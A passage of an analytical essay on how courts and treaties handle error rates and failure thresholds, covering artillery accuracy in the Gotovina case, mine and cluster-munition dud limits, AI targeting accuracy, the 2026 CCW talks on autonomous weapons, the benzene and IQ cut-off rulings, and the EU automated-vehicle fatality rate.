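Pocar made a stronger point when he asked whether a court may use a presumption based on distance at all, or must apply the ordinary principles of humanitarian law directly. Under the direct approach, the judges would have asked whether the crews aimed at military objectives, whether the expected civilian harm was proportionate and whether the commanders took precautions. The majority could have answered Pocar's question without any artillery evidence, and an answer would have helped future trial judges.

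Pocar also thought that the majority had misread the trial judgment on the joint criminal enterprise. In his view, the trial judges had relied on four sets of evidence that reinforced each other: the Brioni meeting, the shelling, the crimes committed after 5 August, and the discriminatory laws. They had found that fear of the shelling drove people out, but had never attributed the departures to the shelling being unlawful. They had also found that people fled after suffering or witnessing murders, looting and other crimes in the following weeks, and had called that deportation too.

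The majority replied that the trial judges had refused to find deportation in villages where they had not found the shelling unlawful. Pocar answered that the trial judges lacked evidence of when, where and how heavily shells fell in those villages, so they could not be sure why people had left. The trial judges had given both reasons, so both readings are fair. The majority has more difficulty explaining the deportations that followed the later crimes, because those deportations did not depend on where any shell had landed.

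Pocar called the majority's innocent interpretation of the Brioni meeting "simply grotesque". The trial judges had considered and rejected the possibility that the participants were discussing how to protect civilians, partly because nobody at the meeting explained how the army would limit harm to them. They also cited a speech Tuđman gave a few weeks after the operation, in which he said the Serbs in Knin were gone "as if they had never been here". The speech is evidence of what Tuđman wanted, but weaker evidence of what Gotovina told the gunners to aim at.

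### What footnote 192 leaves open

The appeals chamber wrote in footnote 192 of the ICTY judgment that it was only examining the trial judges' reasoning, and was not taking a position on whether using weapons with specific ranges of error would be lawful in particular contexts. The acquittal therefore does not mean that 200 metres is too strict a standard for artillery or that an army may lawfully miss by 700 metres, and a commander cannot cite the case as approval for any distance.

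The majority also refused to consider the prosecution's argument that such inaccurate guns were unsuitable for a town, because the prosecution's written briefs had not included it. The refusal protected the defence from surprise, but it let the accused benefit from a large margin of error without having to defend the choice of weapon. Neither set of judges decided whether the army could lawfully fire these weapons into Knin from 25 kilometres away.

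The majority did not object to numerical evidence either. It criticised the trial judges for failing to make "crucial findings and calculations". An expert could have provided the calculations by estimating the error separately for each weapon, distance and day. The majority did not say how precise such an estimate must be, or whether a cautious upper limit would be enough when nobody can establish the exact figure. Trial judges need this guidance most, because wartime records are seldom complete.

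If states kept wide-area explosive weapons out of towns, as Brehm proposed in the study for PAX, courts would less often have to work out from craters where a crew had aimed. But that would not have helped judges decide what happened in Knin in 1995.

In February 2015 the International Court of Justice gave great weight to the Appeals Chamber's ruling when it rejected Serbia's claim that Croatia had committed genocide during Operation Storm. The court was unable to find that Croatia had shelled the Krajina towns indiscriminately in order to cause civilian casualties, and it did not propose its own distance limit.

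## Failure rates fixed in advance for weapons: mines, cluster munitions and AI targeting

The judges in the Gotovina trial chose their limit long after the shelling. Governments have also set error limits before anyone uses a weapon, so that manufacturers can design to them and armies can test against them. The best-known limits are for mines and cluster munitions, which can kill people long after the fighting has moved on. States have not agreed on a comparable limit for weapons that use AI to pick their targets.

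### Mines: 10 per cent after 30 days, 1 in 1,000 after 120

Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which states adopted in May 1996, restricts landmines without banning them. Its strictest numerical limits apply to anti-personnel mines that artillery or aircraft scatter from a distance. An army cannot fence off mines it has fired behind enemy lines, so the mines have to stop working by themselves.

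Under the protocol's technical annex, no more than 10 per cent of the mines that become active may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a back-up that shuts it down, typically a battery that runs flat. The two mechanisms together must leave no more than one active mine in 1,000 still working after 120 days. The same limits apply to anti-personnel mines that soldiers lay by hand outside marked, guarded and fenced areas.

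If an army scatters 10,000 such mines, up to 1,000 may remain after a month, and up to ten may still work after four months. The other 990 no longer function as mines, but they still contain explosive, and a clearance team cannot tell by looking which ten are live.

These limits govern the design of a type of mine. If one mine explodes under a farmer after 200 days, that does not show a breach, because the limits allow a few mines to remain active. Under the 200 Metre Standard, by contrast, each shell that landed more than 200 metres from a military target counted as evidence of a crime. The states bound by the mine limits also agreed to them as law, so the exact figures could be somewhat arbitrary.

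The annex does not specify how to show that a mine complies, including how many mines to test, in what soil or climate, or to what level of confidence. The parties report each year on the steps they have taken to meet the technical requirements, among other matters. They also undertake to consult one another if problems arise, but no international inspector tests the mines.

The 1-in-1,000 limit is hard to verify. To show compliance with 95 per cent confidence, a manufacturer would have to activate about 3,000 mines, wait 120 days and find none still working. If one still worked, the manufacturer would have to test about 4,700 in total. The 10 per cent limit is much easier to verify, since a test of 29 mines is enough if all of them destroy themselves on time.

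A manufacturer could save effort by testing the back-up separately. If 10 per cent of mines fail to destroy themselves, the battery has to run flat in 99 out of 100 of those, and about 300 tests without a failure would support that figure. But this assumes that the back-up works equally well whether or not the self-destruct mechanism has failed. If cold weather both stops the timer and slows the battery's decline, the back-up will be less reliable in the mines that fail to destroy themselves. A link between the two mechanisms can also reduce the danger, since a mine that does not destroy itself because its battery died early is already inactive.

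States that could not comply at once could postpone the limits for older mines by up to nine years, and China and Pakistan were among those that did. Most states soon went further and banned anti-personnel mines in a separate 1997 treaty. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes this move from restrictions to a ban as a response to the weapon's indiscriminate effects. The percentages have recently regained some importance because Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the 1997 treaty between December 2025 and February 2026 but remain bound by Amended Protocol II.

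### The American 1 per cent limit for cluster munitions

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters smaller bombs, as the Orkan and the device dropped on Santo Domingo did. Some of these bomblets fail to explode, and farmers and children may later disturb the duds.

In June 2008 the US defence secretary, Robert Gates, ordered that after 2018 American forces would use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1 per cent of their bomblets unexploded. The limit applied "across the range of intended operational environments". A munition that met it on a desert test range but not in mud would therefore fail if the army planned to use it in mud.

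However, the policy counted only bomblets that failed "after arming". Suppose the shells in a test release 1,000 bomblets. Forty never arm, and nine of the 960 that do arm fail to explode. The official rate is 0.94 per cent, which passes, although 49 unexploded bomblets remain on the ground. An unarmed bomblet is usually less dangerous than an armed one, but a child who finds one cannot tell the difference, and a clearance team has to remove both.

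The Pentagon dropped the deadline before it arrived. On 30 November 2017 the deputy defence secretary, Patrick Shanahan, issued a policy that set no new date and let commanders approve the use of existing stocks until enough safer replacements were available. Since then the 1 per cent limit has applied only to newly bought munitions, which must either meet it or have advanced features that reduce the danger from duds.

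Congress had separately restricted exports to cluster munitions with a dud rate of no more than 1 per cent. In July 2023 President Joe Biden used a waiver to send Ukraine artillery shells whose dud rate the Pentagon put at no more than 2.35 per cent. Military need was an understandable reason in both cases. But a limit that an army can cancel when it becomes inconvenient is a weaker commitment than a binding treaty.

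A percentage limit also does not cap the number of duds. The American M26 rocket carries 644 bomblets, and a launcher holds 12 rockets. If a crew fires all 12 and 1 per cent of the bomblets fail, about 77 duds remain. A munition with ten bomblets and a 5 per cent failure rate leaves an average of one dud for every two munitions fired.

### The M85 in Lebanon

The Israeli M85 bomblet was a good test of whether a low dud rate could make cluster munitions acceptable. It has a self-destruct mechanism meant to explode it if the main fuse fails. Armies that tested it had reported failure rates of around 1 per cent before Israel fired it into southern Lebanon in 2006.

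Norwegian People's Aid, which clears mines and other unexploded weapons, published *M85: An Analysis of Reliability* in 2007. Colin King, a former British army bomb disposal officer, wrote it with Ove Dullum, a Norwegian defence scientist, and Grethe Østern of Norwegian People's Aid. For individual strikes in Lebanon, they compared the number of bomblets the shells had delivered with the number left unexploded. They put the failure rate at about 10 per cent, roughly ten times the usual test result.

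A 155-millimetre shell carries 49 of these bomblets. If 100 shells land in an area, a 1 per cent failure rate leaves 49 duds and a 10 per cent rate leaves 490, a difference that chance cannot plausibly explain.

This kind of count can err in either direction. Investigators who overlook a shell that opened over the site will divide the duds by too few bomblets and overestimate the failure rate. They will underestimate it if residents have carried duds away or some lie buried. Neither error is likely to turn 1 per cent into 10 across several strikes, so the broad finding is much more reliable than the exact figure.

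The paper argued that acceptance tests do not reproduce combat. Bomblets dropped on a hard, level range land very differently from those that fall through trees or onto soft soil and steep slopes. The self-destruct mechanism does not solve every failure either, because a bomblet that has not armed properly may be unable to destroy itself. Lebegern found that artillery also performed differently on the proving ground and in the field.

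### Design features instead of a dud rate

The study appeared while states were negotiating the Convention on Cluster Munitions, and some governments wanted to keep bomblets with self-destruct mechanisms. In May 2008 the negotiators adopted a text with no permitted dud rate. The convention bans cluster munitions and leaves a narrow group of weapons outside its definition. To qualify, a munition must have all five of these features:

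- fewer than ten explosive submunitions
- more than four kilograms of weight in each submunition
- a design that makes each submunition detect and engage a single target object
- an electronic self-destruct mechanism in each submunition
- an electronic feature in each submunition that deactivates it

An inspector can check most of this by opening the munition and reading its specifications, without firing thousands of rounds or arguing over whether the test ground was typical. The M85 fails however well it performs in tests, because each shell holds far too many bomblets and each bomblet is far too light.

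The convention's limits on number and weight, and its requirement to engage a single target, also restrict the area that one munition can cover. A limit on the dud rate could not do this. If every bomblet from the rockets fired at Zagreb had exploded on impact, the dud rate would have been zero and the attack at least as deadly.

The list is also crude because it requires a self-destruct mechanism but sets no minimum success rate for it. An unreliable munition could therefore qualify if it had the required parts, while a very reliable one would be excluded for having ten submunitions. States accepted this imprecision in exchange for a rule that is hard to manipulate. The United States, Russia and Israel did not join the convention, so it did not cover many of the largest stocks.

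The requirement that a submunition detect a single target object concerns weapons that choose their own targets. After a crew fires the shell, for example, the submunition searches for a tank, selects it and fires at it. The ICRC position paper counts such sensor-fused munitions, along with mines, among the autonomous weapons already in use. The convention does not specify how often the submunition must correctly select a tank rather than another object, such as a tractor.

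### Weapons reviews without a pass mark

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that have joined the Protocol to review new weapons and determine whether international law would prohibit their use in some or all circumstances. It names no accuracy figure and prescribes no method. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026), a detailed account of these reviews, gives no numerical threshold for approval either. Reviewers ask whether the weapon can comply with the law in its normal or expected use, and they may approve it subject to conditions.

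Buchan gives the example of an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun. In tests, it distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed, on rough ground and in bad weather. A reviewer could give commanders a checklist that limits the vehicle's use to the conditions in which it performs well. This is more useful than one overall score, which can hide poor performance in bad conditions. If the vehicle is right 99 per cent of the time in good conditions and 80 per cent in bad ones, and 95 per cent of the tests take place in good conditions, the average is 98 per cent. A commander who knew only the average would not expect the vehicle to be wrong 20 per cent of the time in bad conditions.

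A state may set its own accuracy figure for a weapon, but outsiders would rarely know. Buchan notes that states tend to conduct the reviews in secret, and quotes an estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct them at all, although more than 170 have joined the protocol. The United States, which has not joined, reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

Engineers can help make the legal rules testable. *New Capabilities in Warfare* (2012), by Alan Backstrom, a quality manager from the car industry, and Ian Henderson, an Australian air force lawyer, argued that weapons had become too complex for lawyers to review alone. Developers needed to understand the law, and lawyers needed to understand how soldiers would use the weapon, so that they could write sensible operating guidelines together. The argument is convincing, because nobody can test an instruction to "distinguish tanks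 from lorries" until someone has specified the distance, the weather and the tolerable number of mistakes. However, meeting this engineering requirement does not make every attack lawful.

In *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* (2024), the philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood rejects the idea of a single reliability score for a weapon. Wood points out that even the chance that a rifle jams depends on whether the soldier is in a forest or a sandy desert, and on whether the soldier cleans it. An autonomous weapon's reliability similarly depends on the people who maintain it, prepare it and decide where to send it. Wood would therefore compare people using autonomous weapons with people using traditional ones, rather than a machine with a human in a laboratory.

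Wood's best example is the anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a strong radio source and generally cannot tell a military transmitter from a civilian one. If a crew fires it where both are present, it may work perfectly and still destroy a civilian transmitter. Better engineering tests would not reveal a fault in the missile, because the mistake was the crew's decision to use it there.

Wood is less persuasive in suggesting that testing cannot capture the human contribution. An army can test whole crews in realistic exercises, much as the US Army tested artillery units, and report how often each combination of crew and weapon makes a mistake. Such tests would be expensive and cover only some conditions, but a reviewer would learn more from them than from a laboratory score. Manufacturers would also find it harder to blame every failure on the user.

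### Good test results that may mislead

Weapons based on machine learning raise an additional difficulty, because their developers often cannot explain why the weapons classify an object as they do. Without such an explanation, reviewers have less basis for predicting where the rate measured in tests will stop holding. A system that correctly classifies 9,900 of 10,000 representative vehicles may be relying on something that happened to accompany military vehicles in the test pictures, such as a muddy track, and then fail when the enemy moves into a town. Buchan warns that a good test record without an explanation "may be more luck than judgement", which is too sceptical if taken literally, because luck does not produce that many correct classifications.

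Machine errors can also be systematic. If 500 drones run the same software, an unusual water tanker that fools one may fool them all. An enemy can exploit this. Buchan mentions that the appearance of a school bus could be altered so that a system mistakes it for a military transport vehicle. A system's average error rate in tests is a poor predictor of its performance under such attacks, because the enemy looks for the cases in which it fails.

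The ICRC says reliability, accuracy and predictability are critical to deciding whether an autonomous weapon is indiscriminate by nature, but its discussion of that rule sets no minimum for any of them. It compares using a weapon whose output nobody can understand, predict or explain to firing blindly. It is also suspicious of complex swarms whose behaviour people can forecast only as a range of probabilities, and doubts that a commander could reasonably anticipate their effects.

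Relying on probabilities can't be a problem in itself, since gunners do it too. But gunners have measurements of how widely their shells scatter, and a gun does not change its behaviour after firing. The ICRC's objection is much stronger for a swarm or a learning system, because the relevant probabilities may not have been measured and the system may change during the attack.

### Why 99 per cent accuracy does not settle one attack

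Suppose a system searches for mobile rocket launchers. It flags 99 of every 100 launchers it scans, and wrongly flags one of every 100 lorries. The same arithmetic applies to any recognition system.

| Vehicles in the search area | Launchers flagged | Lorries flagged | Lorries as a share of flagged vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 launchers, 500 lorries | 495 | 5 | 1 per cent |
| 100 launchers, 900 lorries | 99 | 9 | 8 per cent |
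| 10 launchers, 990 lorries | About 10 | About 10 | 50 per cent |

The system classifies 99 per cent of vehicles correctly in all three areas. But if it attacks everything it flags, about one strike in 100 hits a lorry in the first area, and about one in two in the third. All three attacks would equally satisfy a treaty clause that required 99 per cent accuracy.

Sari (2026) argues in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the Article 57 duty to verify the target applies to the specific person or object under attack, not to its category. Agreeing that rocket launchers are lawful targets does not show that the object in front of the sensor is a launcher and not a lorry.

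States disagree about how certain an attacker must be. According to Sari's survey of national positions, Norway requires that a target is more likely than not to be lawful, while France and Spain require "reasonable certainty". The United States requires an honest, good-faith belief that does not rest on speculation. Britain gives a possible civilian the benefit of the doubt only when the doubt is substantial. In the third area, a flag from the system alone would not satisfy even the Norwegian test, though it would easily do so in the first.

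Sari thinks it is a mistake to look for one fixed threshold, because the certainty an attacker needs depends on the military advantage and on the risk if the identification is wrong. A commander might reasonably accept more doubt about a launcher that is about to fire on a city than about a parked one. This flexible standard suits a person who can weigh the circumstances, but it is hard to apply to software, which needs a rule for when to strike.

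In practice, someone has to set a numerical threshold for many of these weapons. Sari describes how the operators of an autonomous weapon fix in advance how closely an object must match the target profile before the system treats it as a target. In the example, raising that threshold might reduce wrongly flagged lorries to one in 1,000, while the system finds only 80 per cent of launchers. In the third area, it would then flag eight launchers and about one lorry, and miss two launchers. About 11 per cent of its strikes would hit lorries, down from 50 per cent. The law does not specify the threshold, so a programmer or commander must decide how many missed launchers to accept for each lorry spared.

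Even a perfect match may not identify a lawful target. Some weapons search for a feature closely tied to a target's military use, such as the signal of a known air-defence radar. Others are trained to recognise a type of target by its appearance, and Sari notes that their reliability depends on how well the learned features stand in for the legal category. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that briefly carries soldiers and then returns to civilian use. The bus looks the same throughout, so a recognition test could score a system as correct for identifying it even when attacking it is no longer lawful.

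Even if an AI system identifies a target correctly, an attack on it can violate the rule of proportionality. A strike on a launcher parked beside a crowded clinic, for example, may cause excessive civilian harm. A wrong identification does not automatically make an attack unlawful, because the duty to verify requires every feasible effort, and an attacker who has made that effort can still be mistaken.

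Sari and the ICRC disagree about when someone must make these judgements. In its position paper, the ICRC wants commanders to ensure, before they activate the weapon, that "any and all possible strikes" will be lawful. If this leaves no room for error, it demands a guarantee that no commander could give for artillery. Sari argues that commanders cannot complete the verification before activation, because the weapon has not yet found the object it will attack, so they must keep a person involved, delegate part of the assessment to the machine, or program the weapon to break off whenever civilians may be at risk.

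Sari's reading fits the wording of Article 57 better, but the ICRC's practical advice does not depend on its own reading being correct. The ICRC recommends restricting autonomous weapons to targets such as missiles, warships and military radars, limiting the area and duration of their use, and keeping them away from civilians. Like the design rules for cluster munitions, these restrictions are easier for an outsider to check than an error rate. They would also make the error rate more meaningful by narrowing the conditions in which it has to hold.

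### The UN talks in 2026

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the CCW, whose mine protocol already contains two failure rates. A group of government experts spent 2024 to 2026 preparing elements of a possible new agreement. Its draft text of June 2026, which Sari quotes, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by a human operator.

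According to the ICRC working paper, the draft report that followed in July prohibited the use of such weapons if nobody could anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires. It also called for tests in realistic and varied conditions, and for identification, selection and engagement functions that are "adequately predictable and reliable". The ICRC endorsed this wording without asking for a percentage. Its main objections were that the draft did not prohibit weapons that target people and no longer restricted other weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature.

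"Adequately" is vague, but a numerical limit copied from the mine protocol would not work well for AI targeting. Engineers can count the mines that fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. For a targeting system, the drafters would have to say whether a 1 per cent limit applied to all the objects the system detects or only to those it attacks, and in what surroundings. Even then, each state would choose its own tests. A duty to publish error rates and test conditions would be more informative, though military secrecy makes it unlikely.

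The expert group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The United States and Russia weakened the text before its adoption, so the July wording is an unreliable guide to what the states accepted. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, calls the adopted report "heavily watered-down". Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty but regretted that it did not fully reflect the progress made.

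States then met in Geneva in November for a review conference, where any decision required consensus. A clear majority had supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, but Løvold reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" and that a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" disappeared during the last night. On 21 November the states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the expert group will work on the text in 2027 and 2028, and that states will decide whether to make it legally binding only after it is drafted.

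## When courts review a number set by others: benzene limits and IQ cut-offs

If a regulator writes an acceptable failure rate for AI into law, a developer or an injured person will probably challenge it in court sooner or later. Two US Supreme Court cases suggest what judges would ask about a figure they did not choose. In one, a safety agency had cut the limit on benzene by 90% without finding that the old limit was dangerous. In the other, a state used IQ scores to decide whom it could execute and ignored the test's margin of error.

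### Benzene: a limit based on what factories could achieve

Manufacturers use benzene in motor fuel, solvents and pesticides, and workers who breathe a lot of it over time can develop leukaemia. From 1971 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) limited exposure to 10 parts per million (ppm) of air, averaged over eight hours. In 1978 it lowered the limit to 1 ppm. Industry groups sued, and in *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), five of the nine US Supreme Court judges voted to strike down the new limit.

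OSHA's policy was to presume that no amount of a cancer-causing substance is safe unless someone proves otherwise, and to set the limit as low as the affected industries could manage. It chose 1 ppm on that basis, not by estimating how many workers would fall ill at each level. When it invited comments on its plan, it asked whether 1 ppm was the lowest feasible limit, but not whether 10 ppm was dangerous.

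Only one study provided evidence of extra leukaemia at 10 ppm or below. In that study, Dow Chemical found three leukaemia deaths among 594 workers, where 0.2 would be expected, and the three had apparently never been exposed to more than 2 to 9 ppm. Chance alone would produce three or more deaths in only about one such group in 900. But the three had probably worked with other suspect chemicals, and Dow found no leukaemia deaths among workers with much higher exposure to benzene, so benzene may not have been the cause.

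### Between one in a billion and one in a thousand

The law allowed OSHA to set standards "reasonably necessary or appropriate" for safe workplaces. Justice John Paul Stevens, who wrote the leading opinion, reasoned that "safe" does not mean free of risk, since few people would call driving a car or breathing city air unsafe. So before tightening the limit, OSHA had to find that long-term exposure to 10 ppm more likely than not posed a significant risk to health.

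Stevens did not say how large a significant risk is, but gave two examples. A one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but a reasonable person might well see a significant risk in a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour that is 2 per cent benzene. Stevens left OSHA to decide where a risk becomes significant between these two figures, which differ by a factor of a million. He wrote that the requirement was "not a mathematical straitjacket" and that OSHA had no duty to calculate the exact probability of harm. It could also rely on cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. Only three judges signed this part of the opinion, so it lacked a majority.

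The two examples are closer than they look, because one gives the risk from a single drink and the other gives the risk from regular exposure. At one in a billion per drink, someone who drinks eight glasses of water a day for 70 years, or about 200,000 glasses, has a lifetime risk of about one in 5,000. Any limit on AI failures also has to specify a unit. A chatbot that fails dangerously in one conversation in a billion will still fail about once a day if people hold a billion conversations with it every day.

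OSHA might have been able to justify its limit with evidence it already had. An industry witness estimated that exposure at the time would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year career, that is about a one in 2,000 risk for each worker, fairly close to Stevens's example of a risk that could be significant. But OSHA rejected the estimate as too low, offered none of its own, and never found that two deaths in six years would justify the rule.

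It also mentioned a customary method of setting limits, which divides the lowest level known to cause harm by a safety factor of 10 to 100. Nobody disputed that benzene could cause blood disorders at 25 ppm, and dividing 25 by those factors gives a limit between 0.25 and 2.5 ppm. The new limit falls inside that range, but OSHA did not claim to have derived it this way, and the judges would consider only the findings OSHA had made. A similar demand for reasons led to the rejection of the 200 Metre Standard.

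### The dissent: some risks cannot be measured in time

Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for the four dissenters, thought the leading opinion demanded knowledge that nobody could have. Benzene can take from two to more than 20 years to cause leukaemia, and employers had kept poor records of past exposure. Employers had only recently been required to keep levels near 10 ppm, so direct evidence about exposure between 1 and 10 ppm would not be available in the foreseeable future. Until it was, workers would bear the risk of that uncertainty. Scientists could extend a curve from the effects of high doses to estimate those of low ones, but Marshall considered the assumptions behind such a curve "necessarily arbitrary". He wrote that requiring one would "either paralyze the Secretary into inaction or force him to deceive the public".

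This argument is strong for any new hazard, including a new kind of AI system with no accident record. It is weaker against Stevens's opinion, which allowed rough estimates and errors on the side of caution. Marshall acknowledged that if the court accepted a very rough estimate, OSHA could reissue the rule with better reasons, and the two sides would then differ mainly over how to read OSHA's decision.

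In 1981, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld OSHA's exposure limits for cotton dust. But when OSHA applied the significant-risk test to cottonseed mills in 1985, it found too little evidence to justify lowering exposure there, according to a Justice Department brief. Medical experts agreed that the dust was more than a nuisance and unanimously recommended medical checks on the workers, partly to gather the missing evidence. Stevens had similarly suggested that OSHA could set a benzene limit on imperfect evidence, keep testing workers exposed to levels below it, and lower the limit if they fell ill. An AI regulator could likewise require reports of failures from systems that meet its limit, to check whether the limit is strict enough.

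The benzene ruling interprets one statute, and a legislature can write another differently. Stevens pointed out that Congress had sometimes required the party opposing a rule to prove that a substance was safe, but had not done so here. A law on AI could place that burden on developers. Justice William Rehnquist, who supplied the fifth vote, argued that Congress had unconstitutionally left OSHA to choose between workers' lives and industry's costs. On that view, a legislature that tells an agency to make AI as safe as "feasible" has left the agency the decision that the legislature most needed to make itself.

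### Florida's cut-off at 70

In 2002 the US Supreme Court ruled that the Constitution forbids executing people with intellectual disability. Doctors diagnose the condition from low intellectual functioning, difficulty with the skills of daily life (adaptive functioning), and onset during childhood or adolescence. IQ tests have an average score of 100 and a standard deviation of about 15, so 70 is about two standard deviations below average. Florida's courts treated 70 as a strict limit and would not hear other evidence of disability if a prisoner had no score of 70 or below.

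Florida sentenced Freddie Lee Hall to death for a 1978 murder. Over 40 years he took nine IQ tests, with scores from 60 to 80. The sentencing court excluded the two scores below 70 on evidentiary grounds, which left 71 as the lowest. Under Florida's rule, that score made it irrelevant that Hall's teachers had repeatedly identified him as intellectually disabled and that a lawyer who once defended him could not really understand anything he said.

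A person's IQ score varies from one test to the next with health, practice, the examiner's manner and lucky guesses. The standard error of measurement describes the usual size of this variation, much as the probable error does for a gun. About 68 per cent of scores fall within one standard error of the true score, meaning the person's average over a very large number of tests, and about 95 per cent fall within two. If the standard error is 2.5 points, a score of 71 gives a 68 per cent range of 68.5 to 73.5 and a 95 per cent range of 66 to 76. The U.S. Supreme Court used the same ranges in *Hall v. Florida* (2014), and cited slightly smaller standard errors, 2.16 and 2.30, for two widely used tests.

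The judges held Florida's rule unconstitutional by five votes to four. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for the majority that Florida had made two connected mistakes. It treated the score as conclusive when experts would consider other evidence, and it relied on a scientific measurement while refusing to recognise that the measurement is imprecise. Kennedy also noted that at most nine states had a strict cut-off at 70. A prisoner whose score falls within the test's margin of error must now be allowed to present other evidence, such as school records and testimony about everyday life.

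The margin of error alone would not have invalidated the cut-off. If all true scores near 71 are equally likely before the test, a person who scores 71 has only about a 34 per cent chance of a true score of 70 or below. A state that requires prisoners to prove disability on the balance of probabilities could therefore reasonably find a score of 71 insufficient on its own. But a 34 per cent chance is far too high to justify excluding other evidence, especially before an execution. Florida could have kept 70 as the cut-off if it had allowed for the error and let prisoners with borderline scores present more evidence.

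Justice Samuel Alito objected in his dissent, and again in 2026, that the majority had not said which level of confidence courts must use. The choice can decide a case. With a standard error of 2.5, a score of 73 has a 68 per cent range of 70.5 to 75.5, which excludes 70, and a 95 per cent range of 68 to 78, which includes it. The majority came close to answering when it referred repeatedly to scores of 75 or below, and Hall did not challenge states that used 75 as their cut-off. A cut-off of 75 is still a fixed number, but on the same assumptions a prisoner who scores 76 has less than a 1 per cent chance of a true score of 70 or below.

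Hall got the benefit of the measurement error because a wrongful execution is worse than an unnecessary hearing. An AI developer whose test results are close to a failure limit would usually have a weaker claim to the same treatment, because a mistaken approval would harm the public. A rule that sets a failure-rate limit should therefore specify who gets the benefit of the margin of error, and at what level of confidence.

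### Five scores and no agreed way to combine them

Hall had several scores, but the Supreme Court did not explain how to weigh them together. It took up that question in the case of Joseph Clifton Smith, sentenced to death in Alabama for a murder in 1997. Smith had scored 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74. The federal trial judge noted that the 72 could mean a true score as low as 69, considered other evidence about Smith's abilities, and found in a "close case" that he was intellectually disabled. Alabama complained that the lower court had focused too much on individual scores and too little on their cumulative effect, Amy Howe reported in her SCOTUSblog preview of the Supreme Court argument of 10 December 2025.

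The U.S. Supreme Court dismissed *Hamm v. Smith* (2026) on 21 May 2026 without answering the question, saying in a single sentence that it should not have agreed to hear the case. The vote was five to four, according to News From The States' *U.S. Supreme Court upholds ruling sparing Alabama death row inmate from execution* (2026). The ruling that Alabama may not execute Smith remains in force.

Alito, again in dissent, wanted to tell courts they could use any sound method, and described three: a composite score from all the tests, the median (middle) score, or an expert's judgement of where the scores cluster. Alabama had also suggested the average or the highest score. The table applies several methods to Smith's scores. The ranges for the average and the composites are original calculations, which assume that each test has a standard error of 3 points and that the errors are independent.

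| Method | Result | 95 per cent range | Includes 70? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 74 | Not calculated | Unclear |
| Average | 74.6 | 72 to 77 | No |
| Highest score | 78 | 72 to 83 | No |
| Composite, if the tests correlate at 0.9 | 73.5 | 71 to 76 | No |
| Composite, if the tests correlate at 0.8 | 72.3 | 69 to 75 | Yes |

The composite is lower than the average because fewer people score around 75 on all five tests than on any one of them, so a person who does so ranks lower in the population than a single score suggests. The size of the difference depends on the correlation between the tests, meaning how much people who do badly on one also do badly on the others. Alito called this method mathematically rigorous, but it might not have helped Alabama, because with a correlation of 0.8, Smith's range still includes 70.

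Alito had a stronger case when he criticised an earlier appeal ruling for relying on the lower end of the error range around Smith's lowest score. True scores are more likely to lie near the middle of a range than at its ends, and one low result among many may be a fluke. Alito imagined a student who takes 12 tests, scores 71 on one and between the 80s and 100 on the rest. Nobody would sensibly conclude that the student's true score is 70. However, the appeal court had since rejected the approach Alito criticised and said that it had considered all the evidence together.

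None of these methods removes a systematic error. Kennedy had warned in Hall's case that a flawed test, or one that examiners always give in the same flawed way, can repeatedly produce similar wrong scores. Experts also disagree about whether scores are more likely to be too high or too low. Alito cited research suggesting that the higher scores are more reliable, because anxiety, tiredness and lack of effort pull scores down. An association of disability specialists argued that when all the scores are close to the boundary, the true score may be even lower.

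Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who supported the dismissal, cited this disagreement as a reason not to choose a method. None of the experts at Smith's hearing had combined the scores by any of Alabama's methods, and both sides agreed that the constitution does not prescribe one. This caution is sensible, since the judges had no expert evidence for preferring one formula. But Alito was right that it has a drawback, because a prisoner's life may depend on which expert a judge believes.

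A regulator can avoid this problem by choosing the method before anyone has results to defend. If a rule requires an AI system to fail in no more than 1 per cent of cases, and a developer runs five evaluations, the rule should say whether all five must pass or whether the developer may pool the results, so that the developer and its critics don't each cite only the result that suits them.

In June 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case of Victor Saldaño, a Texas prisoner with four IQ scores. Totenberg (2026) reports in *Supreme Court declines to hear Texas man's intellectual disability case* that Texas is likely to execute him, although experts for both the defence and the state had concluded that the law did not allow it.

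## Automated vehicles: a regulation that names a fatality rate

The European Union has already put a failure rate for AI systems into law, although only in a footnote. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the conditions for approving vehicles that drive themselves without human supervision. It covers robotaxis and other vehicles that carry people or goods within a set area, vehicles that run a fixed route between two hubs, and cars that park themselves. The footnote suggests a limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours.

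### One death in ten million hours

Under the binding text, this limit is optional. Each manufacturer must define its own acceptance criteria, taking into account the available accident data, the performance of careful human drivers, and the state of the technology. The footnote says that 10⁻⁷ "could be considered", and that a manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The regulation defines unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk than a manually driven vehicle would pose in comparable services and situations. Missing 10⁻⁷ therefore does not by itself break the law, and a manufacturer that meets it could still fail if human drivers doing the same job are safer.

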